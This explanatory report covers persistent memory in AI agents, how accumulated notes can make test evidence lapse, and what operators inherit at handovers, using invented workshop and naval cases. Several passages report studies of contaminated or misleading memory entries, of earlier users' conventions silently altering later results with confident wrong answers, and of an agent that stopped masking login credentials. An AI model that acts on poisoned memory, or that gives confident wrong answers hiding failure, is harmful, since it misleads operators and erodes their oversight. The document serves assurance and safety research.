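# Persistent Memory in AI Agents: Operator Handovers and the Gap Between the Certified and the Operating System

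## What an AI agent retains and what a certificate describes

An AI agent is a program in which a trained language model chooses the next step of a task and ordinary software carries it out. Many agents now keep notes, summaries or records of earlier work and read them later. This persistent memory makes an agent more useful to people who work with it for weeks, but it also means that next month the agent may act differently from the one that testers examined, even though nobody has changed its model or software. The difference matters a good deal at an operator handover, when responsibility for a running agent passes from one person or team to the next, because the new operators take over whatever the agent has stored.

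### The parts of an agent

The model reads text and produces text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and in what follows those weights stay fixed once the agent is in service. The model by itself retains nothing from one task to the next. It works only from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The surrounding software fills that window with the operator's request, standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the results of tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a search or an order to a supplier. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" for the model together with its memory, its tools and the loop that calls them. Its term "deployed system" also includes the operators and their organisation.

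A session is one continuous stretch of work. On Anthropic's platform for hosted agents, each session starts with an empty context by default, and whatever the agent has built up is lost when the session ends, according to the company's *Using agent memory*. Persistent memory is information that an agent writes during use and can read in later sessions. A retrieval corpus is an indexed collection of documents that the agent searches for material to put before the model. People or other systems may maintain it. AWS's *Agent memory and state management* also distinguishes the two, and treats an organisation's document collections as a supplement to what the agent itself remembers. Accumulated state, which covers both, is everything retained from use that can affect later behaviour.

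An invented case is enough to show that fixed weights do not fix behaviour. An agent buys parts for a workshop.

1. Monday, memory empty: the day operator asks for bearings, and the agent orders them from Harlow, the cheapest approved supplier.
2. Tuesday: the day operator grumbles that Harlow's last parcel came late, and the agent stores the note "Harlow is late, prefer Brandt."
3. Wednesday: the night operator sends Monday's request word for word, and the agent orders from Brandt.

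The weights, instructions and tools were the same on Monday and Wednesday. The night operator never heard the complaint and may not know the note exists.

### From a remark to an order

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that run over many sessions, divides the memory pipeline into writing, storage, retrieval and use. The Harlow note passed through all four stages.

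The content of the conversation changed when it was stored as a sentence. The operator had reported one late parcel, but the note contains a general judgement and a rule. The note also lacks provenance, a record of where a stored item came from, when, and through which steps. The night operator could therefore read the whole note without learning that it rests on a single complaint.

The sentence is stored outside the model, in a file or a database, where it outlives the conversation that produced it. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it.

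Retrieval copied the note into Wednesday's context window. Some products leave this step to the model. When a developer switches on the feature described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Anthropic's servers add a system prompt instruction for the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else. In Anthropic's worked example, a user wants help with a customer-service ticket. The model lists the directory, finds one file of service guidelines and another of refund policies, and opens the guidelines. It then offers to help write a response based on them and asks for the ticket's details. It has not yet opened the refund file, so nothing in that file can have affected its answer.

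In the last step, use, the model reads the note alongside the request and produces an answer. The note influences the model, but the model may not follow it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the guide to memory in the coding agent Claude Code, describes stored instructions and notes as context, not enforced configuration. An agent could read the Harlow note and still buy from Harlow. Information can go missing or go wrong at any of the four steps, and the operator sees the same wrong purchase whichever step failed.

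### Forms of memory in current products

Notes in files are the easiest form to inspect. At the start of every session, Claude Code reads instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself about build commands, debugging and the user's preferences. Automatic note-taking is on by default. The agent's notes have an index file called MEMORY.md, and the software loads only its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. The agent opens the more detailed files when it needs them. An entry's position in a file can therefore determine whether the model sees it at the start of a session. OpenAI was more cautious with its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a feature that is off by default, and advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in checked-in documents.

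Running summaries replace a long history with a shorter account. Anthropic's version, compaction, summarises the whole conversation when it nears the limit of the context window, so that the session can continue. Anthropic recommends also using memory files for information that must not be lost. A summary counts as persistent memory only if the software keeps it for a later session.

Other systems store passages more or less as they were written and search them by similarity. A separate model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The software converts the new request $q$ in the same manner and scores every stored passage $d$ by the cosine of the angle between the two:

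$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

It then copies the few highest-scoring passages into the context window. Retrieval corpora often work this way too. Some searchable memories work without vectors. For example, the tool described in Docker's *Memory Tool* keeps entries in a small database and finds them by keyword.

In the fourth form, a model extracts facts from conversations and stores them as separate entries. ChatGPT's original saved memories depended on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added what it calls dreaming, in which ChatGPT curates memories from the chat history in the background. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job of the same name for hosted agents, still a research preview. The job reads a memory store and transcripts of past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and outdated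 entries replaced. It leaves the old store unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one. Background jobs like these matter for testing because they can change an agent's memory between sessions, when no operator is giving it work.

### Two formulas

Zhu and colleagues write the growth of memory as a single update rule:

$$M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))$$

Here $M(t)$ is the memory at the start of session $t$, $H(t)$ is the dialogue of that session, and $U$ is the procedure that writes to memory. The full version of the rule also lists the settings of $U$: the model that does the writing, its prompts and any word limit. These stay constant unless someone changes the configuration. Applying the rule twice gives $M(2) = U(U(M(0), H(0)), H(1))$, so the memory at any date depends on the starting memory and on every session since, in order. If two copies of an agent are identical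 when they leave the test laboratory, their memories begin to diverge once their sessions differ.

The second formula describes the answer:

$$y \sim p(y \mid x, R(x, M(t), D(t)))$$

Here $x$ is the request, together with its standing instructions and the conversation so far, $D(t)$ is the retrieval corpus at time $t$, and $R$ is whatever the agent retrieves from memory and the corpus for this request. The model $p$ assigns a probability to each possible output, and $y$ is drawn at random from that distribution. In the workshop, $p$ stayed the same all week. The most likely supplier changed because $R$ was empty on Monday and contained the note on Wednesday.

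The formulas also depend on each other, because an agent's output becomes part of $H(t)$ and so enters the memory that shapes its next choices. The sessions in the first formula can belong to different operators. Anthropic lets several sessions share one memory store and synchronizes what they write, so one team's conversation can change what another team's agent reads.

A tester can hold $M(t)$ still by using a memory snapshot, a saved copy of memory at one moment. The tester can then give the agent a fixed probe set, the same list of questions or tasks, at each snapshot. Zhu and colleagues do something close to this by having the agent answer test questions from its memory at set checkpoints without writing to it.

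### What testers examined and what they approved

Engineers call the thing under test the test article. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent which retains state is not the same test article from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. The certified configuration is the record of versions, settings and starting state that the test evidence and approval refer to. The operational state at a given time is that configuration plus everything the agent has accumulated since.

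Current developer platforms record the first of these much better than the second. Anthropic's *Define your agent* defines an agent as a versioned configuration that includes a model, a system prompt, tools and a few other fields. The version number starts at 1 and rises only when an update changes the configuration. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent versioning* describes a similar system for the company's data platform, where a named version is a snapshot that nobody can edit. Anthropic's configuration does not include memory. Developers attach a memory store when they start a session, and the agent can write to it by default. The store keeps its own history, with a new memory version for every change to an entry, so an agent can remain at version 1 while its store changes thousands of times. Developers can also override the model, instructions or tools for a single session without creating a new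 agent version. To reconstruct what was running on a given day, an investigator would need the agent's version number, any overrides for that session, the contents of the attached stores and the state of any corpus the agent searched. Anthropic may delete past memory versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of entries still in use. Anyone who wants the full history has to export it.

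Test results justify confidence only as part of an assurance case. Richard and colleagues, following earlier work on AI assurance, divide the case into claims, evidence, and an argument. Claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in service.

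Suppose the workshop's owners claim that the agent will almost never buy from an unapproved supplier. Their evidence is 500 varied test requests, run with an empty memory, that produced no violations. If the trials are independent, this result supports a failure rate below about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, for requests like those in the test, answered from $M(0)$. To apply that bound to Wednesday's agent, the owners would usually argue that the model, instructions and tools are unchanged. Testers call this assumption evidence currency, meaning that results still apply until someone declares a change to the configuration. When the system has memory, the bound can fail even if the model, instructions and tools are unchanged, so the 500 results give weaker support for the owners' claim.

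Different parties rely on such a case in different settings. In outside certification, a body independent of the developer checks evidence against a published standard or regulation and issues a certificate, as aviation authorities do for aircraft designs. In a developer's own release testing, the company picks the tests, runs them and decides whether to launch. For military systems, Richard and colleagues separate testing, which produces data, and evaluation, which judges the data against criteria, from the determination to field the system. The authority making that determination is usually outside the test organisation and weighs the evaluation alongside operational need, cost and schedule. It may properly accept a system with known weaknesses because the need is urgent, which a certification body applying a fixed standard has far less room to do. "Certified configuration" is a convenient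 name for the recorded baseline in all three settings, including those without a certificate.

### Other reasons an agent may behave differently

Several other things can change an agent's behaviour, and the second formula helps to distinguish them. Retraining changes the weights and therefore $p$. A model update replaces the model, which also changes $p$, and changes $U$ if the same model writes the memory. Both normally appear in the configuration record. A shift in incoming data changes $x$, for example when the workshop starts servicing electric vehicles and the operators ask for parts that no test included. Conventional monitoring of machine-learning systems concentrates on such shifts and on performance scores, and Richard and colleagues argue that it does not capture failures in memory and tool use well. Memory changes behaviour through $R$ and leaves $p$ and $x$ unchanged.

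The operators may want such a change. If Harlow has become unreliable, an agent that kept ordering from it would be worse than one that stopped. The term "state drift" is narrower. It means a change in behaviour that is caused by accumulated state and justified by neither new facts nor an authorised instruction. The Harlow note is hard to classify because it is based on one new fact but includes a preference that nobody authorised.

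Run-to-run variation is the spread among repeated runs that start from the same task, configuration and memory. It comes from the random draw of $y$, and Richard and colleagues cite studies in which language models gave varying results even under settings that users expect to be deterministic. Each step an agent takes affects the next, so a small early difference can grow. If Monday's agent would have chosen Harlow nine times in ten, a single order to Brandt on Wednesday is weak evidence that the agent has changed, but ten orders to Brandt in ten runs from Wednesday's snapshot would be hard to attribute to chance. For comparison, testers can run the same requests on a frozen reference copy, a second instance kept exactly as certified, with its starting memory. Chance variation can also have lasting effects, because an early order to Brandt may prompt the agent to write a note in Brandt's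 favour, and every later request then starts from a different memory.

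## Why test results can lapse when no change has been declared

The workshop's owners tested their agent with an empty memory and then let it keep notes. By Wednesday, when it ordered from Brandt, its configuration record was still accurate and its 500 test results were still genuine, but the results described the agent with an empty memory, and it now had notes. Whether that is a serious problem or a technicality depends on a short argument, and a sceptic can dispute each of its premises.

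### The argument in steps

1. What an agent does depends partly on its accumulated state.
2. That state changes in ordinary use, without anyone editing the configuration.
3. Testers sampled the agent's behaviour in only some of the states it can reach, often just in the empty one.
4. The people responsible re-test when someone declares a change to versions or settings.
5. Therefore the agent's behaviour can leave the range that the tests covered without anything prompting a re-test.

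Premises 1 and 2 are easy to accept as possibilities, since memory that never affected behaviour would be pointless. Later sections report experiments on how large the effect is in practice. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that serve many tasks over weeks or months, treats an agent's safety as changing over time, depending on what its memory has gathered. In one of its examples, a user asks for a routine health check. Earlier sessions have made it normal for the agent to work close to login credentials, and the volume of stored material has diluted the cues that might have led it to mask them, although no single memory operation went wrong.

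A little arithmetic shows how much the tests lose. Let $f(M)$ be the probability that the agent buys from an unapproved supplier, on a typical request, when its memory is $M$. The 500 clean trials support $f(M(0)) < 0.006$. Now suppose that a share $w$ of the requests in service meet a memory that the testers never sampled, and let $\bar f$ be the average failure rate for those requests. The overall failure rate is

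$$F = (1-w)\,f(M(0)) + w\,\bar f$$

The trials put no limit on $\bar f$, which could in principle be anything up to 1, so by themselves they guarantee only that $F < 0.006(1-w) + w$. If the agent handles a tenth of requests with an untested memory, this upper bound rises from 0.6 per cent to about 10.5 per cent. Once the agent keeps notes every day, $w$ approaches 1 and the guarantee disappears.

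The 500 trials did not test whether a stored note about late parcels would make the agent ignore the approved list. The owners would say this is unlikely, and they may well be right, but they would be relying on a separate belief about how stored text affects the model.

So the conclusion is that the evidence may no longer support the claim. It does not follow that the agent has become unsafe, that its behaviour has changed at all, or that the original approval was a mistake. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, give this distinction a notation. They write $\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E)$ for the confidence that a decision $D$, such as keeping a system in operation, is warranted by the evidence $E$. The decision stands while

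$$\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E) > \tau(D)$$

where $\tau(D)$ is a threshold that the organisation sets in advance, higher where mistakes cost more. Confidence can fall below the threshold while the system works as well as ever. In their invented example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both report 94 per cent accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout and logs every case in which a clinician overrules it, while the other has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can defend its decision much better, though patients may fare equally well at both. The notation does not tell anyone how to calculate confidence, and Srivastava and Sah leave the choice of method to each organisation.

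### What established testing takes for granted

Premise 4, about declared changes, concerns how testers work, and its most detailed support comes from the military review by Richard and colleagues. They screened 26 documents on testing, assuring or certifying AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mostly directives from defence ministries, frameworks from test agencies and advisory reports, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice only if the document gave enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They then listed each method's assumptions about the system under test, keeping only those that the description stated or directly implied. About a dozen interviews in July and August 2026, with people they knew personally, helped them interpret the documents.

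Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions that testers make, and argue that agents weaken all of them. Testers assume that they can divide behaviour into meaningful classes, specify the inputs, and list in advance the tools and services the system will connect to. They also assume that repeated trials are comparable, that evidence stays current, and that the system's objective stays fixed. Finally, they assume that tested components still behave predictably after assembly and that a human operator can understand the system well enough, and early enough, to stop it. The assumptions about comparable trials and current evidence matter most for an agent that keeps notes.

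Testers keep test results current by freezing the model, controlling versions and re-testing after defined changes. These measures work only if the version record covers everything that affects the agent's behaviour, and it omits what the agent has retained or inferred. Freezing the memory too would solve the problem but often defeat the product's purpose, as it would for a naval system meant to carry information about the surrounding sea from one watch to the next.

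Regression testing, the usual safeguard, does not help much when no change has been declared. It repeats old tests on a new version of a system to check that nothing has broken, so only a new release triggers it. Richard and colleagues found that it offers no method for setting a new baseline when a system's behaviour has changed but its configuration has not.

Repeatability is the assumption that repeated trials under fixed conditions are independent draws from a stable process. The 0.6 per cent bound depends on it. If testers clear the memory between trials, the trials are independent, but all 500 test the agent with an empty memory. If they let the memory build up, they see more realistic states, but a note from the third trial can affect the fortieth. Richard and colleagues cite statistical work showing that correlated errors can make uncertainty look smaller than it is.

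A standard formula from survey sampling indicates the cost. Suppose $n$ trials come in runs of $m$, with memory carried over within a run, and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same run. The trials are then worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the workshop runs its 500 requests as ten sequences of 50, and $\rho$ is 0.1, they are worth about 85. A clean result would then support a failure rate below about 3.5 per cent. To have both realism and independence, the testers would need many memories that had grown separately, which costs far more than sending 500 requests.

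Richard and colleagues set out the limits of their review. It covers public sources from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO, so classified programmes may already deal with some of these gaps. Formal documents also under-represent informal practice and newer arrangements such as continuous authorisation to operate, under which a system keeps its approval through ongoing checks. Most importantly, they inferred the strain on the eight assumptions from the properties of agents and the descriptions of test methods, without fielding an agent to see whether its test evidence failed. Their work makes premise 4 credible for documented military practice, but other sectors have their own triggers for re-testing, and medical and transport regulators in particular need separate treatment.

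### Expiry conditions for evidence

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a much broader review, reaches a similar diagnosis. It covers 262 papers, selected from 4,767 records, on agent evaluation, software assurance, systems that control physical equipment, runtime monitoring and regulation. It uses the term evidence decay for cases where a system once judged acceptable no longer merits the same claim because its operating context has changed. The causes it gives include accumulated memory, revised tools, shifts in the incoming data and ageing benchmarks. Many tool revisions come with a version number that could prompt a re-test. Evidence currency, as Richard and colleagues define it, concerns the harder case in which the operators have nothing to declare.

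Mirto and colleagues agree that memory is part of what sets agents apart. They point out that engineers have long dealt with stale data and with programs whose results vary, but memory that the agent itself can change makes its behaviour depend on history and lets adaptations accumulate within a single deployment. Earlier behaviour is then no longer a stable baseline for regression tests. An assurance claim can become out of date even though the agent never fails a release test.

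Mirto and colleagues' most practical idea is the evidence-expiry condition. It specifies which changes invalidate a claim, which monitoring signals are sufficient warning, and how much testers must then repeat. In the workshop, the claim about unapproved suppliers might expire whenever the agent stores a note that names a supplier. An attempted order to an unlisted firm would be a warning, and testers might respond by repeating the purchasing tests from a snapshot of the current memory. A note about the workshop's opening hours would not affect that claim but might affect one about delivery times. Mirto and colleagues therefore attach the trigger to the claim, whatever the source of the change. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out, for agents, when a contaminated memory requires a fresh evaluation.

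Srivastava and Sah picture decay as a curve, in which confidence starts at $\mathrm{Conf}_0$ at time $t_0$ and falls at a rate $\lambda$:

$$\mathrm{Conf}(D \mid E(t)) \approx \mathrm{Conf}_0\, e^{-\lambda (t - t_0)}$$

Srivastava and Sah call the formula illustrative and say that real decay is often discontinuous. The smooth curve is especially misleading for memory. If an agent sits idle for a month with nothing writing to its store, its memory gives no new reason to doubt its test results, although the world around it may have changed. A single badly worded note can invalidate a test result within an afternoon. Srivastava and Sah advise organisations to re-certify according to the measured rate of decay rather than the calendar. For an agent with memory, a sensible measure would have to count what the agent has stored and used as well as the days that have passed.

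Research on the subject is sparse. Mirto and colleagues classified only 14 of their 262 papers as mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, against 105 on behaviour. Their largest query searched for drift by name, so the choice of search terms probably doesn't explain the low number. However, a single reviewer did the screening, and each paper received only one main label, so a benchmark for long-running agents could easily be classified under behaviour. The count measures the amount of published research, not its quality.

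### Filled and empty memories in current tests

Premise 3 claims that testers sample only some memory states, which is close to certain, and that they often sample only the empty one, which is plausible. The second claim is plausible partly because hosted sessions at Anthropic start empty by default, but public documents give an incomplete picture of what developers do.

System cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model, are organised around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, presents pre-deployment evaluations. Such evaluations can include invented memories, but not the notes that a particular customer's agent will write after release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) updated its GPT-6 Astra card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A changelog can record a product launch, but if one customer's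 dot stores enough over a winter to behave differently, there is no launch date to prompt another entry.

Developers test agents with filled memories for some purposes. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the company optimises the feature against internal benchmarks for long-running agents that improve across sessions. Those benchmarks measure performance, so an agent could get better at its work from one session to the next while becoming less careful about a limit they don't test.

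Letta, a company whose software gives agents a persistent identity, comes closer to a safety test. In its evaluations, one model acts as an auditor and tries to provoke the agent into violating a written constitution of 17 tenets, and another model judges the result. The company compares runs with and without Letta's own instructions, and both include the scenario's state and memory. Each model gets six runs per tenet. Even if all six were independent and showed no violation, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Six runs are enough to catch frequent violations but far too few to rule out rare ones. The memory is also supplied with the scenario rather than built up over months of service.

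Researchers have gone further in testing agents with deliberately filled memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents with misleading or contaminated entries in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and customer service, and defines 36 ways of failing. In one type of test, several stored sources repeat the same bad advice, which the agent may trust because the sources agree. These hostile or badly damaged memory states may look quite different from the notes left by a well-meaning operator with a complaint about parcels. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective paper, recommends that evaluations cover outdated memories and effects that persist across sessions. It also cautions that existing findings do not establish how common memory failures are in deployed systems.

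These examples show that some developers test agents that already hold memories. The test results can still lapse, because an agent that passed with fifty carefully constructed memories will go on to write a fifty-first. The owners then need a reason to think that the new memory resembles the fifty in the respects that matter.

### Four objections

The 500 trials covered only one value of the agent's memory, and the owners want to make a claim about many. This gap remains even if memory is only another input, as a software engineer might say. On that view, stored notes reach the model as text, just as the request does, so Wednesday's agent is the same system reading slightly more text. It needs no new certification, just as a calculator needs none when someone types a new number. This is a good answer to the loose claim that an agent becomes a different system whenever it stores a sentence,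 but it doesn't show that the test results hold for other memory contents.

Testers of ordinary software handle very large input spaces by dividing them into classes and trying a few members of each. Richard and colleagues observe that this works even when the space is infinite, provided the classes are meaningful. It is hard to know how to divide free-text memory into such classes. "Harlow is late" and "Harlow is late, prefer Brandt" look like the same kind of note, but the second contains an instruction. The agent also writes this input itself and rereads it on later requests, often without the requester's knowledge. These difficulties matter little where the memory holds only a few structured fields, such as a delivery address and a currency. Testers can vary those fields like any other setting, so the objection succeeds in that case.

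Another reply is that a certificate can cover every state the agent may reach, which is true for some claims. Suppose the workshop's purchasing software, which the agent cannot edit, rejects every order to a supplier outside the approved list. No stored note can then lead to such a purchase, as long as the agent has no other way to pay. Richard and colleagues describe executable constraints of this kind, in which a checker inspects each action as the model's output becomes a tool call. For a claim that rests entirely on the checker, premise 1 is false, and tests of the checker stay current however much the memory grows. The method suits fixed limits on action, but it cannot be used to certify that Brandt was a sensible choice.

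Owners who need a claim of that looser kind could test a sample of memory states instead. If they grew 500 separate memories from realistic histories, tested the agent on one purchasing request with each, and found no failures, the result would support a failure rate below 0.6 per cent, averaged over memories of the same kind. That would be a real improvement on testing the empty state, but an average can hide a memory with which the agent fails every time. If one history in a thousand produced such a memory, a sample of 500 would miss it in about 61 per cent of attempts. Across a thousand deployed agents the failure rate would be only 0.1 per cent, well within the claim, yet one team would be running an agent that always fails. Operators who take over a running agent need to know how that particular agent behaves.

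A nurse learns on every shift without retaking her licensing examination each morning. The comparison shows that approving something that learns is coherent, and it rules out any demand to re-test an agent after every stored note. But her licence rests on more than the examination. Hospitals supervise her and have long experience of how trained people change with practice, and some other professions, such as airline flying, require regular checks. The equivalent evidence for an agent would concern the update rule $U$ and how hundreds of sessions of it change behaviour, which tests of $M(0)$ do not show. An agent's lessons also spread more easily than a nurse's, since several sessions can read the same store and act on the same mistake that afternoon. The comparison fits quite well with Richard and colleagues' conclusion that some of the evidence can come only from service, so the decision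 to field an agent becomes a continuing one.

Finally, the change may be small, or it may be an improvement. Anthropic promotes memory as a way for agents to "learn from every session", and Brandt may have been the better supplier on Wednesday. Small changes often leave an approval intact, because approvals usually have some slack. If the workshop can tolerate a failure rate of 5 per cent and its tests supported 0.6 per cent, the true rate could rise eightfold and still be tolerable. In Srivastava and Sah's terms, confidence may decline a good deal and still exceed the threshold.

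Owners have a weaker case when they argue that the agent has improved. An agent that has learned which supplier delivers fastest may please every operator while its purchases move towards prices that the purchasing rules forbid. The owners also cannot tell whether a change is small or beneficial until they measure it against the same requirements as before. That is a re-test, though it could be a short one, with a few dozen well-chosen requests and a snapshot of the current memory.

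## What the next operator inherits at a handover

When the night operator takes over the workshop's agent, the day operator can give her a manual, a password and the test report. She also gets the agent's memory of the day operator's sessions, which perhaps neither of them has read. In most handovers between people, whoever did the earlier work leaves, but the agent stays and keeps working from what it has stored.

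### What passes between operators

The Harlow note mixes an observation about one parcel, an inference about the supplier and a preference for Brandt. The memory may also hold explicit instructions, unfinished plans (perhaps a half-completed order for motors) and permissions, such as a supplier login or the day operator's approval to spend up to £500 that week.

The entries in an agent's memory can go wrong in different ways. An observation may be out of date, and an inference may never have been true. An instruction should count only while the person who gave it has authority over the work, and a plan only while somebody still wants the result. A permission may have ended with the previous operator's shift. A good colleague would treat these differently without much thought, but in the agent's memory they may all be short sentences in one file, which the model reads alongside the new operator's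 request.

Plans can carry over even when nobody mentions them. Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent drafts options for a military campaign over many sessions and keeps its planning history, so its early options influence the later ones. A planner who joins halfway could give the agent entirely new directions and still receive options shaped by assumptions she has never seen.

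Designers can limit what the next operator inherits. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace that one colleague saves and another loads. The workspace holds task specifications, tool settings, generated code and a version history, but no conversation transcripts, reasoning traces or logs of tool calls. The second colleague therefore doesn't inherit the first one's passing complaints, but she also can't look up why a setting is there.

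### A radar contact over three watches

Richard and colleagues' main example of a handover is a naval watch rotation. An agent maintains a shared picture of what surrounds a group of ships, combining surface radar, airborne surveillance, submarine acoustic sensors and reports from allies. It also chooses which platforms to query based on where it judges the picture to be incomplete. The relieving officer inherits an up-to-date picture, but it combines earlier observations with the agent's inferences from them, without marking which is which. The officers' shared awareness improves, but each relieving officer is less able to judge how far to trust the picture. As at the workshop, nobody has declared a change that would prompt a re-test.

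An invented case shows how an error could develop in this illustrative scenario. At 21:40 the radar picks up a slow contact near fishing grounds, with no transponder signal. The agent tells the officer that it is probably a fishing vessel, and the officer, who is busy watching other things, agrees. The agent then stores a note that the contact is a fishing vessel, omitting "probably".

| Watch | What the officer knows | What the agent's memory holds | What the logs show |
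|---|---|---|---|
| 20:00 to midnight | A slow radar contact, probably a fishing vessel | "Contact 31: fishing vessel, 6 knots" | One radar track, no sighting, and a reply containing "probably" |
| Midnight to 04:00 | The display shows a fishing vessel | "Contact 31: fishing vessel, steady since 21:40" | No query to any other sensor about contact 31 |
| 04:00 to 08:00 | The display shows a fishing vessel, present all night, which has now turned towards the ships at 18 knots | "Contact 31: fishing vessel, steady since 21:40, now 18 knots" | A change of course and speed, still no sighting |

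The problem gets worse during the second watch, although nothing happens. The agent looks for gaps in the picture, and a contact with a firm label doesn't look like one, so the agent never asks the patrol aircraft for a closer look. By 04:00 the note mentions hours of steady behaviour, which reads like confirmation even though nobody has learned anything more about what the contact is.

The missing word can then decide what the third officer does. Suppose the original guess deserved 80 per cent confidence, and that a sudden turn towards the ships is ten times as likely from some other kind of vessel. If $p$ is the probability of a fishing vessel before the turn, the probability afterwards is

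$$p' = \frac{p}{p + 10(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.8$ this gives 29 per cent, and the officer would surely want the aircraft to investigate. If she treats the label as practically certain, say $p = 0.99$, it gives 91 per cent, and she may conclude, with equally sound reasoning, that the crew is heading home.

The third officer could not have found the error in the configuration record, which lists the same model, instructions and tools for all three watches. A history of memory versions would not have helped either, because the first version of the note already lacked "probably". The log of the first watch would have revealed the problem if the officer had known to search it. A workspace without tool logs and transcripts would have removed even that chance. The simplest remedy would have been to label the note with its source, as "agent's inference, radar only, 21:52".

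### Mistaken expectations of an inherited agent

The third officer made a mistake because she misunderstood the agent's label. A handover can also fail because the previous operator's instructions still affect the agent, or because one person's information reaches somebody who should not have it. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. If the night operator at the workshop reads the Harlow note, an order to Brandt will no longer surprise her, but the agent will still prefer Brandt. If she deletes the note, the purchases may return to normal, but the day operator's supplier password may still be in the agent's memory.

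According to the human-factors research that Richard and colleagues review, an operator needs a usable mental model of a system's current state, likely next actions and performance limits to supervise it effectively, as well as the authority and time to intervene. A new operator can build that model from the manual, the test report and her predecessor's account. But the manual and the test report predate the agent's notes. Her predecessor knows how the agent answered his own requests, but he may not know which of his remarks it saved.

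The next operator could also easily overestimate what the agent knows. If her predecessor told a colleague aloud why the workshop avoids a certain supplier, but typed only the rule, the agent has the rule without the reason and cannot tell her when that reason no longer applies.

Experience with the same product may not prepare the incoming officer for the agent she inherits. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that trust in automation follows recent successes and failures, and can diverge from what the system can do. An officer who has spent a year with an identical agent on another ship may arrive confident, with expectations that fit that agent's memory.

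People who mainly monitor a system also detect its failures later than people who operate it, and they need time to reconstruct its state before they can step in. A new operator presumably needs more time. Explanations from the system may not help, because in some tasks they improve reliance and in others they make people rely on it too much. Richard and colleagues conclude that mental models remain useful but must be updated continuously, with the system's help, rather than taught only once. They leave methods for testing supervision to later research. Much of their evidence comes from people supervising automation, vehicles and robots, so applying it to an agent with inherited notes is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

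### Earlier instructions that still act

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how one person's instructions affect the next person's results. They wrote 34 conventions that were sensible for the user who introduced them but wrong for somebody else. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks on a related subject, all of which the agent had completed correctly without the convention. They ran each task with and without the earlier user's interaction in shared memory, three times per pair, and counted how often the result changed.

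One setting is a simulated Slack workspace where the agent can see everyone's past conversations. In one case, a user accepts the agent's explanation that the #general channel is only for official announcements. When a later user asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general, the agent posts it in #random and reaches half as many people. In the other setting, an agent writes code to query hospital databases and reuses stored solutions to earlier questions. If one user asks for costs to the nearest whole number, the agent might round a later user's figures too.

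The earlier conventions changed 57 per cent of the Slack results, 60 per cent of the results on one hospital database and 71 per cent on another. On the second hospital database, 98 per cent of the failures were confident wrong answers that gave no sign anything was wrong. On the first, which has a more complicated structure, the agent produced no answer in 41 per cent of the failures, which a user would have noticed.

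Yang and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each interaction before the agent stored it, keeping facts and useful steps but removing personal preferences and local definitions. This cut contamination on Slack from 57 to 6 per cent. On the hospital databases, contamination fell only from 71 to 33 per cent and from 60 to 41 per cent. The model had removed the sentence describing a convention but left the code that carried it out. Conventions about how to work through a problem were especially persistent, because they shaped the whole solution and no single line contained them. A new operator who finds nothing objectionable in an agent's notes could therefore still inherit her predecessor's habits through a stored script.

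These percentages do not measure how often contamination happens in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to clash with the later tasks and tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The experiment does show that contamination occurs readily when a stored convention doesn't fit the task. Yang and colleagues also scored only conventions that should not have been carried over. A real successor would want the agent to keep some conventions, such as a hospital unit's agreed definition of "last year", and wiping the store would delete those too.

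Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) infer in *VehicleMemBench* that interference between users is not the main challenge in shared memory, and their results give some support for this. They simulated 50 groups of three people who share a car, each group with more than 80 recorded events in which preferences form, conflict and change. They made 500 requests and checked whether the agent left the car's settings exactly right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 90.6 per cent of requests when the researchers supplied the correct memory, and on 64.8 per cent when it relied on its own running summaries. With its own summaries, it scored 67.8 per cent on requests that involved a conflict between occupants' preferences, slightly above its overall rate. Preferences that depended on circumstances, such as the weather or the time of day, were generally harder.

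That inference is weaker than it looks. With the correct memory supplied, the same model handled 92.6 per cent of the conflict requests, so relying on its own summaries lowered its score by about 25 points on those requests too. Every request also came from a history involving three people, so comparing types of request cannot show how the agent would have done with a single occupant. The benchmark does establish that an agent can both lose preferences and apply them to the wrong person, and an incoming operator may meet both problems in the same memory store.

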